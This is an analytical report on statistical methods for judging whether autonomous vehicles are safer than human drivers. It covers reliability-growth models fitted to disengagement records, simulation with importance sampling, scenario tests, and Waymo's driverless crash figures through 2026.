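Restarting the count gives a quick signal but is prone to false alarms. A fleet whose rate was still 0.50 would have a 28% chance of a death within 67 million miles. On the same schedule, the evidence becomes significant at the 5% level at the fourth death, 16 months after the update. If the analyst also restarts the count at every later release, the first and fourth deaths are never counted together. The evidence would then be significant only if at least three deaths occurred in one six-month period. A fleet with a rate of 1.50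 has a 19% chance of that in each period, so detection would take 2.6 years on average.

Refitting makes the growth model slow to detect the increase. An analyst who instead freezes the forecast at 600 million miles and compares it with later deaths also gets a significant result at the fourth death. This is a better use of the model, but it treats the forecast as exact. Pan and colleagues recommend comparing failure records before and after each change, which avoids that assumption but needs more data than this fleet has. A fleet whose rate had always been 1.50 would have five or fewer deaths in 600 million miles 12% of the time. Five deaths in the first 600 million miles therefore cannot establish at the 5% level that a rate of 1.50 is an increase, however long the fleet drives afterwards.

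Waiting for four deaths to reveal a software fault would be terrible, so a developer would look at more frequent events first. If there were about 62 injuries per death, as with human drivers, and the update also tripled injuries, four injuries would provide the same statistical signal in about 4.3 million miles, or eight days.

Zhao and colleagues think a growth trend could support a safety claim if developers had sound evidence that every update reduces dangerous failures. They say such an argument has yet to be invented and may be infeasible. Without it, the growth bound of 1.42 depends on the assumption that the sixth release followed the pattern of the first five, and that release has driven only 100 million miles.

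### A growth forecast as a prior belief

Zhao and colleagues think growth models are better suited to supplying the prior belief in a conservative Bayesian test. The forecast would give the probability that the next release meets a target, and that release would then have to drive a certain distance without a death. Unlike pure extrapolation, this requires some evidence from the new release.

The invented record shows how much a forecast can contribute. By the method behind Wheeler's table, the confidence that the current rate is at most half the human rate, or 0.55, is only 48%. If the assessor takes this as the prior probability for the seventh release and wants 95% confidence that its rate is at most 1.10, the formula for conservative Bayesian inference gives

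n = [ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.48/0.52)] / (1.10 − 0.55) = 5.5

in units of 100 million miles. The release would have to drive about 550 million miles without a death, twice as far as in a zero-failure test. Stricter or looser targets do not help much, and the shortest distance is still about 540 million miles. Five deaths are too few for the growth forecast to justify a useful prior.

A forecast with 90% confidence in the same target would shorten the test to about 136 million miles, but the forecast may be overconfident. If the seventh release has tripled the rate to 1.50, it has a 13% chance of driving 136 million miles without a death, compared with 2% for the 272 million miles of a zero-failure test.

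Using such a forecast therefore requires evidence of calibration, meaning that forecasts made with 90% confidence come true at least 90% of the time. Even if every forecast proved right, showing this at 95% confidence would take 29 forecasts, or more than 14 years of half-yearly releases. For forecasts made with 99% confidence, it would take 299 forecasts and about 150 years. A developer could collect forecasts faster by including minor releases or other fleets, if it is reasonable to assume that the model is equally reliable for them.

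Forecasts are also hard to check. Testers observe only the distance to the next failure, not the failure rate itself, and with one death every 200 million miles, most releases would end before a death occurred. Zhao and colleagues consider accident records too sparse for such checks. They propose fitting the growth model to hazardous situations, taken from disengagement logs after removing unnecessary interventions and adding dangers that the safety driver missed. This would provide enough events to test calibration, though the share that would be fatal is still unknown. They also note that researchers have rarely checked growth models at the high confidence levels that a safety case needs.

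If the forecast is based on the first 600 million miles, the Bayesian test must not count those miles again and has to start from zero miles with the new release.

The methods differ in their assumptions and in what a successful result would establish:

| Method | Assumes | Data needed | Direction of error | What it can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all versions | The average of past versions represents the current one | Total miles and deaths | Too pessimistic if updates have helped, too optimistic if the latest did harm | That the average rate so far is below the human rate |
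| Restart at each release | The rate is constant within a release | Miles and deaths for each version | No bias from old versions, but a very high bound on a short record | The current release, after at least 272 million miles |
| Extrapolate the trend | Every release, including the latest, follows one smooth curve | The distance at each death, a clear starting point and at least two deaths | Too optimistic after a harmful update, and unstable with few deaths | The current rate if the curve holds; otherwise it is only a planning forecast |
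| Growth forecast as a Bayesian prior | The forecast is calibrated at the stated confidence | A long series of checked forecasts, plus miles by the new release | Too optimistic if the forecasts are overconfident | The current release, with a confidence only as sound as the forecast |

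## Growth models fitted to records of test driving

Deaths are too rare to fit a growth model to, because the model needs a steady supply of failures. Disengagements, when a safety driver takes over, happen thousands of times more often per mile than deaths do in human driving. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing AVs on the state's public roads to report their disengagements and test miles every year. The reports were public, so outside researchers could fit growth curves to them.

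### Early fits and forecasts

Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, used the records of the two companies with the most test miles in California. Waymo had driven over 1.4 million miles there, and Cruise, then General Motors' AV subsidiary, about 141,000. The records gave mileage only by month, so Merkel plotted each company's cumulative disengagements against its cumulative distance and fitted the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz curves by least squares.

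The Musa-Okumoto curve typically differed from the observed totals by about 2.5 disengagements for each company, and the Gompertz curve by 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. Merkel then refitted the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the remaining months. The fitting procedure produced no plausible Gompertz curve for either company. The Musa-Okumoto forecasts were broadly right, though Waymo had more disengagements than predicted and Cruise had fewer.

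The errors look small partly because Merkel fitted running totals. Each month's total includes all the earlier months, so the totals stay close to a smooth curve even if the monthly rate varies widely.

Zhao and colleagues gave growth models a harder test in 2019, using 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. They too had only monthly figures, so they placed each month's disengagements at random points in that month's miles, and repeated this to check whether the placement affected the results. They used eight growth models to predict the distance from each disengagement to the next, based on the record up to that point. The models' predictions differed. The Goel-Okumoto model, for example, predicted longer distances than the others.

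A calibration check tested the models for bias. When a model predicts a 30% chance that the next gap will be shorter than a certain distance, the gap should turn out shorter about 30% of the time. Most of the models failed this check, some because they were too optimistic and others because they were too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto came closest to passing.

Recalibration corrects a model by using its past errors. Suppose 70% of past gaps were shorter than the model's median forecast, when only half should have been. The model is too optimistic, so the analyst finds the probability level at which half of the past gaps were shorter than the forecast. If that is the 35% level, the new median forecast is the distance for which the model gives a 35% chance that the next gap will be shorter.

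After recalibration, most of the models agreed much more closely. Zhao and colleagues then compared how much probability each model had given to the observed gaps between disengagements. After the 400th disengagement, the four models that roughly agreed had predicted these gaps better than the recalibrated Goel-Okumoto model, which was still too optimistic. Their best estimate of Waymo's median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. In a Poisson process, that corresponds to an average of 10,100 to 11,500 miles. Waymo's actual average over the two years to November 2019 was close to this, at 12,100 miles.

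The result is encouraging for the method, but the best model for one stretch of data may not be the best for the next. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend running several models and continuing to check their forecasts, instead of choosing one in advance because its assumptions seem reasonable.

### What better data and error estimates changed

From December 2017, companies had to give the date of each disengagement, so analysts no longer had to work from monthly totals. Hong and colleagues used the first 24 months of dated reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They modelled the disengagement rate per 1,000 miles as a function of the calendar date and adjusted for how far each car had driven. They fitted the Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull curves, as well as a spline, a flexible curve that can follow irregular changes in the rate. They compared the fits by the Akaike information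 criterion (AIC), a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for a model with more parameters, so a lower score is better.

No standard curve was best for all four companies. Gompertz scored best (lowest) for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI, and Musa-Okumoto for Zoox. Waymo's Gompertz score was 0.08 lower than its Musa-Okumoto score, which is far too little to choose between them. The spline scored 13 points lower than the best standard curve for Waymo and 19 points lower for Pony AI, so the rates at these two companies changed in ways that none of the standard curves captured.

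Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved at every company except Zoox, whose rate stayed at about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles. By November 2019, the rate was about 0.05 at Waymo and Cruise and 0.1 at Pony AI. The improvements at Waymo and Pony AI are less impressive than they sound. With the published parameters, Waymo's Gompertz curve rises from 0.076 to 0.094 over the first eight months before falling to 0.056. Pony AI's curve starts at about 10, but all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove roughly 10 miles a day.

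In September 2026, Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements with a simpler model, in which each company's rate changes by a constant percentage every month. Waymo's monthly counts varied twice as much as expected from a Poisson process, and Pony AI's three times as much, so Pan and colleagues widened the standard errors to match. The intervals in the table extend 1.96 of these standard errors on either side of the estimate.

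| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo had the most miles and the lowest disengagement rate, but its trend over the two years could be anything from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's figures called for continued monitoring, not a report of progress. Waymo's monthly counts vary more than they would if disengagements were independent, so its 224 disengagements carry about as much information as 110 independent ones. New routes or changes to the fleet could explain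 the extra variation, but the monthly data cannot show which.

A company's total disengagement count can also hide faults that are not improving. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, separated Waymo's disengagements by cause, using cars that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022. Disengagements attributed to software became more frequent at first and then much rarer after about six months. The power-law curve of the Crow-AMSAA model fitted them poorly because it cannot rise and then fall. Disengagements attributed to perception, such as a camera or radar failing to detect an object accurately, showed no improvement. After about 100 days they settled at one per car every four years, and per mile they became more frequent in cars that had driven over 18,000 miles.

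These trends are hard to interpret because the analysis measures time and distance from the day each car entered service. A software update normally reaches old and new cars together, so a car's age is only weakly related to the age of its software. Jäger and colleagues had no information on software versions and assumed that all the cars in their software analysis ran the same version.

Jäger and colleagues also compare Waymo's driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, using a test that assumes a constant crash rate instead of a growth model. By February 2024, the driverless cars had covered 1.24 million miles with at most two at-fault crashes that carried a meaningful risk of injury. Human drivers, at their rate of one such crash per 170,000 miles, would likely have had about seven over that distance. This gives 97.6% confidence that Waymo's rate was lower. But Jäger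 and colleagues judged fault themselves from brief crash reports, and a third such crash would have reduced the confidence to 93%. They could not plan a similar test for deaths because they had no count of fatal crashes among the human drivers.

### Why fewer disengagements may not mean fewer deaths

The fits show that disengagements per mile often fall along a curve regular enough to forecast from. Using that curve for deaths requires another step, which Min, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, express as a formula:

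failure rate = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₖpₖ

Each λ is the rate of one type of disruptive event, and each p is the probability that an event of that type becomes a failure. If the events are disengagements and the failures are deaths, p is the chance that someone would have died without the safety driver. The growth models estimate only the sum of the λs.

The total number of disengagements can fall while the danger increases. Suppose 99 of every 100 disengagements are harmless precautions and one is dangerous. The company halves the harmless ones, but an update doubles the dangerous ones. Over the same distance there are now 51.5 disengagements instead of 100, and the expected number of deaths has doubled.

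Safety drivers often take over when nothing bad would have happened. Merkel had to count these takeovers because the reports did not contain enough information to exclude them. Drivers also miss hazards, and a hazard that nobody reacts to does not appear in the record. Pan and colleagues therefore call disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" and warn against pooling it with collisions unless the analysis explicitly models severity.

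Zhao and colleagues think that better software probably makes safety drivers less able to intervene when needed, because they trust the car more and follow the traffic less closely. For example, the drivers of an AV that makes 10 dangerous errors per 100,000 miles might catch nine of them at first, but only seven after they relax. The disengagement rate would fall by 22% without any improvement in the software, and the number of uncaught errors would triple.

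Real crash data are inconclusive. Merkel discusses a study by Favarò and colleagues, who found that Waymo's accidents rose in proportion to its mileage up to 2017. Its crash rate therefore stayed flat while its disengagement rate fell. Merkel replies that safety drivers had probably prevented many crashes and that other motorists contributed to some of those that happened. Both points are reasonable, but they also make crashes during supervised testing a poor guide to how the car would do without supervision.

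Differences in reporting also make comparisons between companies unreliable. California's old definition covered failures of the technology and cases where safety required the driver to take over. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old reports as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Since the regulator's own accounts differ, companies may well have applied the rule differently too. Zoox's disengagement rate was seven times Waymo's, but Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, and the reports do not show how much of the difference came from the streets, the software or the reporting. Merkel also warned that if regulators made a low disengagement rate a condition of approval, companies might tell their drivers not to intervene in marginal cases.

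Finally, a good trend can hide a harmful update, as in the invented fleet, and can fail to reveal rare faults at all. Cruise and Pony AI, the two companies with clear downward trends, are also the only two that the DMV had taken action against by June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the driving software of a Pony AI test car, which hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. Two years later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver had knocked the person into its path. No forecast of disengagements would have predicted these accidents, though they do not show that the earlier improvement was false.

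### How the unknown ratio swamps the fit

The earlier projection from Waymo's record depended on the unknown share of disengagements that would have been fatal without a safety driver. The disengagement rate is known much more precisely. It was 8,265 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval of about 6,900 to 10,000 after allowing for the extra variation that Pan and colleagues found.

If the fatal share is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the implied fatality rate is between 8.3 and 0.083 deaths per 100 million miles. The car could be anywhere from over seven times as deadly as human drivers to 13 times safer. Treating the ranges for the fatal share and the disengagement rate as independent 95% intervals and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range whose upper end is 101.5 times its lower end. Removing all statistical error from the disengagement rate would reduce that ratio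 only to 100.

At the 2025 human rate of 1.10, the critical share is about 1 in 7,500. An analyst could show with 95% confidence that the true share is lower by examining about 22,500 disengagements and finding none that would have killed anyone. At one disengagement every 12,100 miles, Waymo would need to drive 272 million miles to collect that many, the same distance that the zero-failure test requires.

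The two distances are equal at any disengagement rate. If disengagements are half as common, the cars must drive twice as far to record the same number, but the critical share also doubles, so the analyst needs only half as many. Counting disengagements therefore shortens the test only if the analyst has other evidence of how likely each one was to cause a death.

### Cleaned records as a prior belief or a planning tool

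Zhao and colleagues give the best reply to these objections. They propose cleaning the data before fitting the curve and using the forecast only as a prior belief.

Cleaning the data could help a great deal, even if it discarded most of them. Suppose that reviewers kept only 22 of Waymo's 224 disengagements as truly hazardous, and that the fatal share of these was uncertain by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The event rate would be less precise, but the ratio of the upper to the lower end of the range for the fatality rate would fall from 101.5 to about 12. The review would be hard to do well, because reviewers would have to judge what would have happened without the driver and search ordinary driving logs for missed hazards, which the disengagement reports do not contain.

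Growth models need less justification when a company uses them to plan tests, because a mistake in the plan wastes time or money but does not by itself put an unsafe car on the road. Min and colleagues describe a method by Zheng and colleagues that uses disengagement data to choose the length of a test. The method balances the risk of accepting a bad vehicle, the risk of rejecting a good one, the time required and the chance of passing.

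The company can also use a forecast to detect that something has changed. At 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles in a month should have about five. If disengagements were independent, 11 or more would occur by chance in 1.4% of months. If the variance of the monthly counts were twice that of a Poisson process, like Waymo's, this would happen in about 6% of months. An alarm set at 11 would still be useful, but it would go off falsely every year or two.

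### California ends the reports

California stopped requiring disengagement reports when the DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. The department said it dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters on the draft rules had also argued that reporting routine deactivations was a burden. Companies drove over 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, including 4.2 million with no safety driver to take over.

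Companies must now report total mileage, cars that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to drive them away, and system failures after which a test driver takes over. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

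Hard braking is useful for growth models because recording it does not depend on a safety driver's judgement. But hard braking is sometimes the right response, and a failure to brake for a pedestrian would not appear in the count. The new category of system failures excludes precautionary takeovers, which should remove many harmless events from the data. It is less clear whether companies must report a takeover when the software works as designed but misjudges a situation, although such errors matter a great deal for safety. Because the new category is narrower than the old one, combining the two series would probably show a sudden improvement in 2026 even if the cars had not changed.

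## Miles driven in simulation

In simulation, a developer can keep one version of the software unchanged, run it in thousands of simulated cars at once and crash them without hurting anyone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "simulated deployments", which estimate how often the car would crash if the company removed the safety driver. But if deaths are as rare in simulated traffic as in real traffic, measuring a rate of one death per 100 million miles to within 20% still takes 96 deaths, or 9.6 billion simulated miles.

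Large companies can simulate distances of that order. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) report in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that Waymo had simulated 15 billion miles. That is enough to measure one version of the software once, but Waymo took several years to accumulate it.

### Importance sampling

Most simulated miles are uneventful and provide almost no information about crashes. Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving, then weights the results to correct for the difference.

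Suppose that in natural traffic another car cuts in sharply once every 100,000 miles, and that the AV crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and at no other time. Its true rate is then one crash per 10 million miles, so an ordinary simulation would need a billion miles to produce 100 crashes.

The tester instead makes a cut-in happen in every second mile. This raises its probability by a factor of 50,000, so each resulting crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. In 20,000 simulated miles there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Together they count as 0.002 crashes, which over 20,000 miles is one per 10 million miles, the natural rate. The estimate is as precise as the one from a billion ordinary miles.

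In general, if the tester simulates n drives, the estimator is

crash rate per drive = (W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + … + WₙCₙ) / n

C is 1 if a drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight W is P/q, where P is the probability of the drive's events in natural traffic and q is their probability in the test. If a drive has several altered manoeuvres, W is the product of their separate weights.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests equals the natural crash rate, as long as the test can still produce every event that could cause a crash in natural traffic. But a single test can be badly wrong. Suppose the AV also has a fault that causes a crash once every 10 million miles in ordinary driving, which doubles its true crash rate. The test includes only 10,000 miles without a cut-in, so it has a 0.1% chance of recording such a crash. Nearly every test would therefore give half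 the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. About one test in 1,000 would record the crash and give a rate 500 times too high.

Altering many manoeuvres can also let a handful of drives with enormous weights determine the result. If each manoeuvre is equally likely to have a weight of 0.5 or 1.5, the variance of the product of the weights is about 8 for 10 manoeuvres and about 5 billion for 100.

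### Adversarial traffic

Feng and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by leaving most of the traffic unchanged. For each nearby car, their program multiplied the natural probability of every possible manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash, then added the products. It changed the behaviour of only the car with the highest total, and altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the AV. The program used a simpler driving model to predict the chance of a crash, because the tester does not know how the AV will react. A poor prediction makes the test slower but does not bias it, because the altered car still follows its natural behaviour some of the time.

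Researchers tested two simple driving programs on simulated 400-metre highway drives. In ordinary simulation, measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 43.9 million drives for the first program and 141 million for the second. With adversarial traffic, it took 87,400 and 23,200 drives, about 500 and 6,000 times fewer. The second program crashed in 4.6% of the adversarial drives, but after the results were weighted to correct for the adversarial traffic, its estimated rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles.

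Earlier methods had achieved speed-ups of this size. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) cites work that was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. Those methods handled only short encounters with a few cars, whereas the 2021 method works in continuous traffic.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when a car should make a dangerous manoeuvre. Such networks learn poorly from ordinary traffic because almost nothing dangerous happens in it. They therefore discarded the uneventful moments, more than 99% of the data, and trained the network on the rest. On simulated highways, the network reduced the number of test drives needed by a factor of about 900 to 2,300.

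Researchers tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two empty test tracks. A computer added virtual traffic, and the car reacted as if the other vehicles were there. Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 156 tests on a highway track and 117 at Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban track. With ordinary virtual traffic, it would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

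These studies measured crashes, which are far more common than deaths. In 2021, Feng and colleagues used a human highway rate of one crash per 479,000 miles, while the country has about one death per 91 million miles.

### The Mcity assessment

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned this research into a test that an independent body could run without access to the AV's software. Simulated human drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles real records. In *Part II* (2026), the simulated humans have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan data. The match is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the tuning and does not show that the simulated drivers behave realistically around an AV.

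Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity in 936 hours. It had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. In a separate test of 14 basic skills, such as following another car or turning left across traffic, it failed eight. The laps also revealed faults the researchers had not been looking for. For example, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout after replanning its path around an entering car, and its developers fixed the problem.

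The assessment was useful for finding faults, but it was an easy test of the statistical method because crashes were so common. At 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, an ordinary simulation would produce 96 crashes in about 32,000 miles. A rate of one death per 100 million miles is 300,000 times lower. Liu and colleagues graded crashes by the difference in speed at impact, with everything above 15 miles per hour in the top category, so they would need a separate injury model to estimate deaths. They also gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so the assessment tested its decisions but not its ability to detect pedestrians.

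The result is very different from the 2023 track tests. Measuring a crash rate to within 30% at the 90% confidence used in those tests takes about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic. The 21 million tests at Mcity therefore imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests. If each test covered roughly a mile, Autoware crashed about 2,000 times as often in the 2026 assessment. The two studies used different versions of Autoware and different traffic models, which may explain the gap. Even so, a 30% margin of error is a poor guide to how much the crash rate can change from one simulation to another.

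The probabilities in the sampling formula printed in *Part I* add up to 3,000 instead of 1, and the formula omits the natural behaviour that kept the 2021 estimate unbiased. The formula is probably misprinted, since the text describes a weighted average that includes natural behaviour.

### Errors that more simulated miles cannot remove

Importance sampling estimates the crash rate in the simulated world. If real drivers cut in three times per 100,000 miles instead of once, the AV in the earlier example would crash three times per 10 million miles on real roads. More simulation would only make the wrong estimate, one per 10 million, more precise. The estimate would be wrong by the same amount if the real AV crashed in 3% of cut-ins instead of 1% because its cameras detected the other car later than the simulated ones do.

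Suppose the real fatality rate could be up to three times the simulated rate, and a simulation gives 0.50 deaths per 100 million miles. The table shows the 95% upper confidence bounds for increasing simulated distances.

| Simulated miles | Simulated deaths | Upper bound on the simulated rate | Upper bound on the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 10 | 0.85 | 2.54 |
| 20 billion | 100 | 0.59 | 1.77 |
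| 200 billion | 1,000 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| 2 trillion | 10,000 | 0.51 | 1.52 |

The bound on the real fatality rate can never fall below 1.50, three times the simulated rate. Human drivers have a rate of 1.10, so no amount of simulation can show that the AV is safer, even though its simulated rate is less than half theirs. Importance sampling would produce the result in the last row sooner but would not lower the limit.

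To show that the real fatality rate is below 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the developer would need a simulated rate under 0.37 and evidence that the real rate is no more than three times the simulated rate. Getting that evidence by counting real deaths would take 272 million miles without a death, the same distance as the zero-failure test that the simulation was supposed to replace. Crashes and near misses are easier to compare, but the developer must then assume that the simulator is at least as accurate for deaths as for these events.

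*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* proposes a way to compare simulated results with real ones. In its worked example, an AV has near misses in 17 of 500 real traffic situations, or 3.4%. After the simulator is improved, the AV has near misses in 58 of 2,000 simulated situations, or 2.9%. From these results, the developer can certify with 95% confidence that the two rates differ by at most two percentage points. The developer then simulates 50,000 situations and, after allowing for that difference, gets a 90% interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real near-miss rate.

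The 500 real situations alone give a 90% interval of 2.1% to 4.7%. Adding the simulation made the estimate less precise, because the allowance for simulator error was larger than the sampling error it removed. A stricter tolerance would help, but showing that the simulator meets it would take more road data. For deaths, a tolerance of two percentage points would be useless.

Learned world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to generate how a scene looks and develops, may reduce the simulator's errors. Liu and colleagues suggest using them, together with better sensor simulation, to test an AV's perception and to make simulated people behave realistically for longer. They add that closing the gap between simulation and reality will take more research. Fatal crashes are a particular problem because recordings of ordinary driving contain hardly any, so a model would have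 little from which to learn how often they occur.

Other recent work aims to find weaknesses in the AV. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines real and virtual vehicles and makes the surrounding traffic more aggressive when the AV drives well. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) describes a neural network that challenges the AV at an adjustable level of difficulty. Crashes in such tests can reveal faults, but testers can use them to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic only if they know how much more likely the test made each manoeuvre.

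### Scenario-based testing

Many developers test scenarios instead of simulating continuous traffic. A scenario is a short situation, such as a car turning left across the AV's path, with specified speeds and distances. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo draws on police crash databases, recordings of human driving and its own earlier tests, and checks that its scenarios cover all known types of crash. Such coverage is useful, but it does not give a failure rate. For that, the tester needs

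failure rate per scenario = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₖfₖ

where each θ is the probability that the AV fails in one type of scenario and each f is the share of real driving situations that are of that type.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* argues that current practice provides no way to determine when to stop testing or how much risk remains afterwards. Even complete coverage of a list of scenarios leaves the remaining risk unknown. Scenario tests also may not improve safety more than ordinary miles do. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Fixing many such faults would barely improve a system's reliability.

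For example, suppose a tester divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 types of scenario. One type makes up 0.01% of real driving and another 10%, and each contains a fault that appears in 1% of tests of that type. The tester has a 63% chance of finding each fault, although the one in the more common type causes 1,000 times as many failures on the road. If the tester instead drew 10,000 situations at random from real driving, they would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding the common fault and about a 1% chance of finding the rare one. Scenario tests are therefore better than random driving for finding rare faults but worse for finding the faults that cause most failures. They may still be the better choice if the rare fault is the one that causes deaths.

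The Mcity assessment partly answers the criticism because its simulated laps sample continuous traffic with known probabilities and so produce a crash rate. Its test of 14 skills is still open to the criticism. Liu and colleagues report 95% confidence for a skill that the AV passes, but that confidence depends on the assumption, which the test does not check, that an AV that passes one case will also pass all sufficiently similar ones.

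### Reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has also run simulations based on real fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. It excluded crashes with missing records, unsuitable maps, speed limits above 45 miles per hour or no ordinary light vehicle that the software could replace. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the purpose of the study, reconstructed the vehicles' movements in the remaining 72.

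The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result. The other road user took no evasive action, which made crashes harder to avoid. In 52 of the 91 simulated roles, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, for instance by running a red light or drifting out of the lane. It avoided all 52 crashes without any emergency braking or swerving.

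In the other 39 roles, the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 crashes and made four less severe. The last three were unchanged because another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

These results are good evidence that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people. They can't be used to calculate an AV's fatality rate, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, and an AV may crash in situations that people handle easily. Scanlon and colleagues warn that these crashes may not represent the ones a widely deployed AV would have.

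In the Chandler reconstructions, the software failed to avoid a crash in seven of the 91 simulated roles. As a rough estimate, if that share applied nationwide, the human rate of 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles would fall to 0.13. But if the software also caused 1.56 new fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 64 million miles, its total rate would equal the human rate, and the results of the reconstructions would not change.

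The 2021 study also compared Waymo's software with the drivers who had crashed, some of whom may have been drunk or distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. In 16 conflicts that someone else had started, Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model reduced it by 84%.

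No real person is as consistently attentive as this model, so even matching it would be a strong result. However, the software's lead is only two crashes. If the software avoided every crash that the model avoided, they differ in only those two cases. Even if they were equally good drivers, both cases would go in the software's favour a quarter of the time. The comparison also covers only the response to an emergency. The model starts from the software's own driving before the conflict, as Waymo explains in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, so the test does not measure which would get into fewer conflicts.

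## What driverless fleets have shown by 2026

By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven enough miles without a driver to allow a direct comparison with human drivers on public roads. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver in the vehicle, which it calls rider-only miles. About 92 million of them were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The table compares the fleet's crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

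| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

A serious-injury-or-worse crash is one in which police record at least one incapacitating injury or death. The first row therefore includes deaths, but Waymo does not report them separately.

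### How Waymo counts its crashes

The crash data come from reports that a federal order requires companies to file with NHTSA whenever an automated vehicle is in a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or sets off an airbag, or in which a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck. For the most severe category, Waymo also requests the police report and counts the worst injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car. If the police report does not arrive before publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown.

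This delay matters because the count of three has not changed for some time. Waymo reported 35 fewer serious-injury-or-worse crashes than expected through December 2025, a 92% reduction, which implies three crashes against an expected 38. The figures through March 2026 from Waymo (2026), 47 fewer and a 94% reduction, imply three against an expected 50. The fleet apparently added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 without another such crash, though late police reports could still raise the count.

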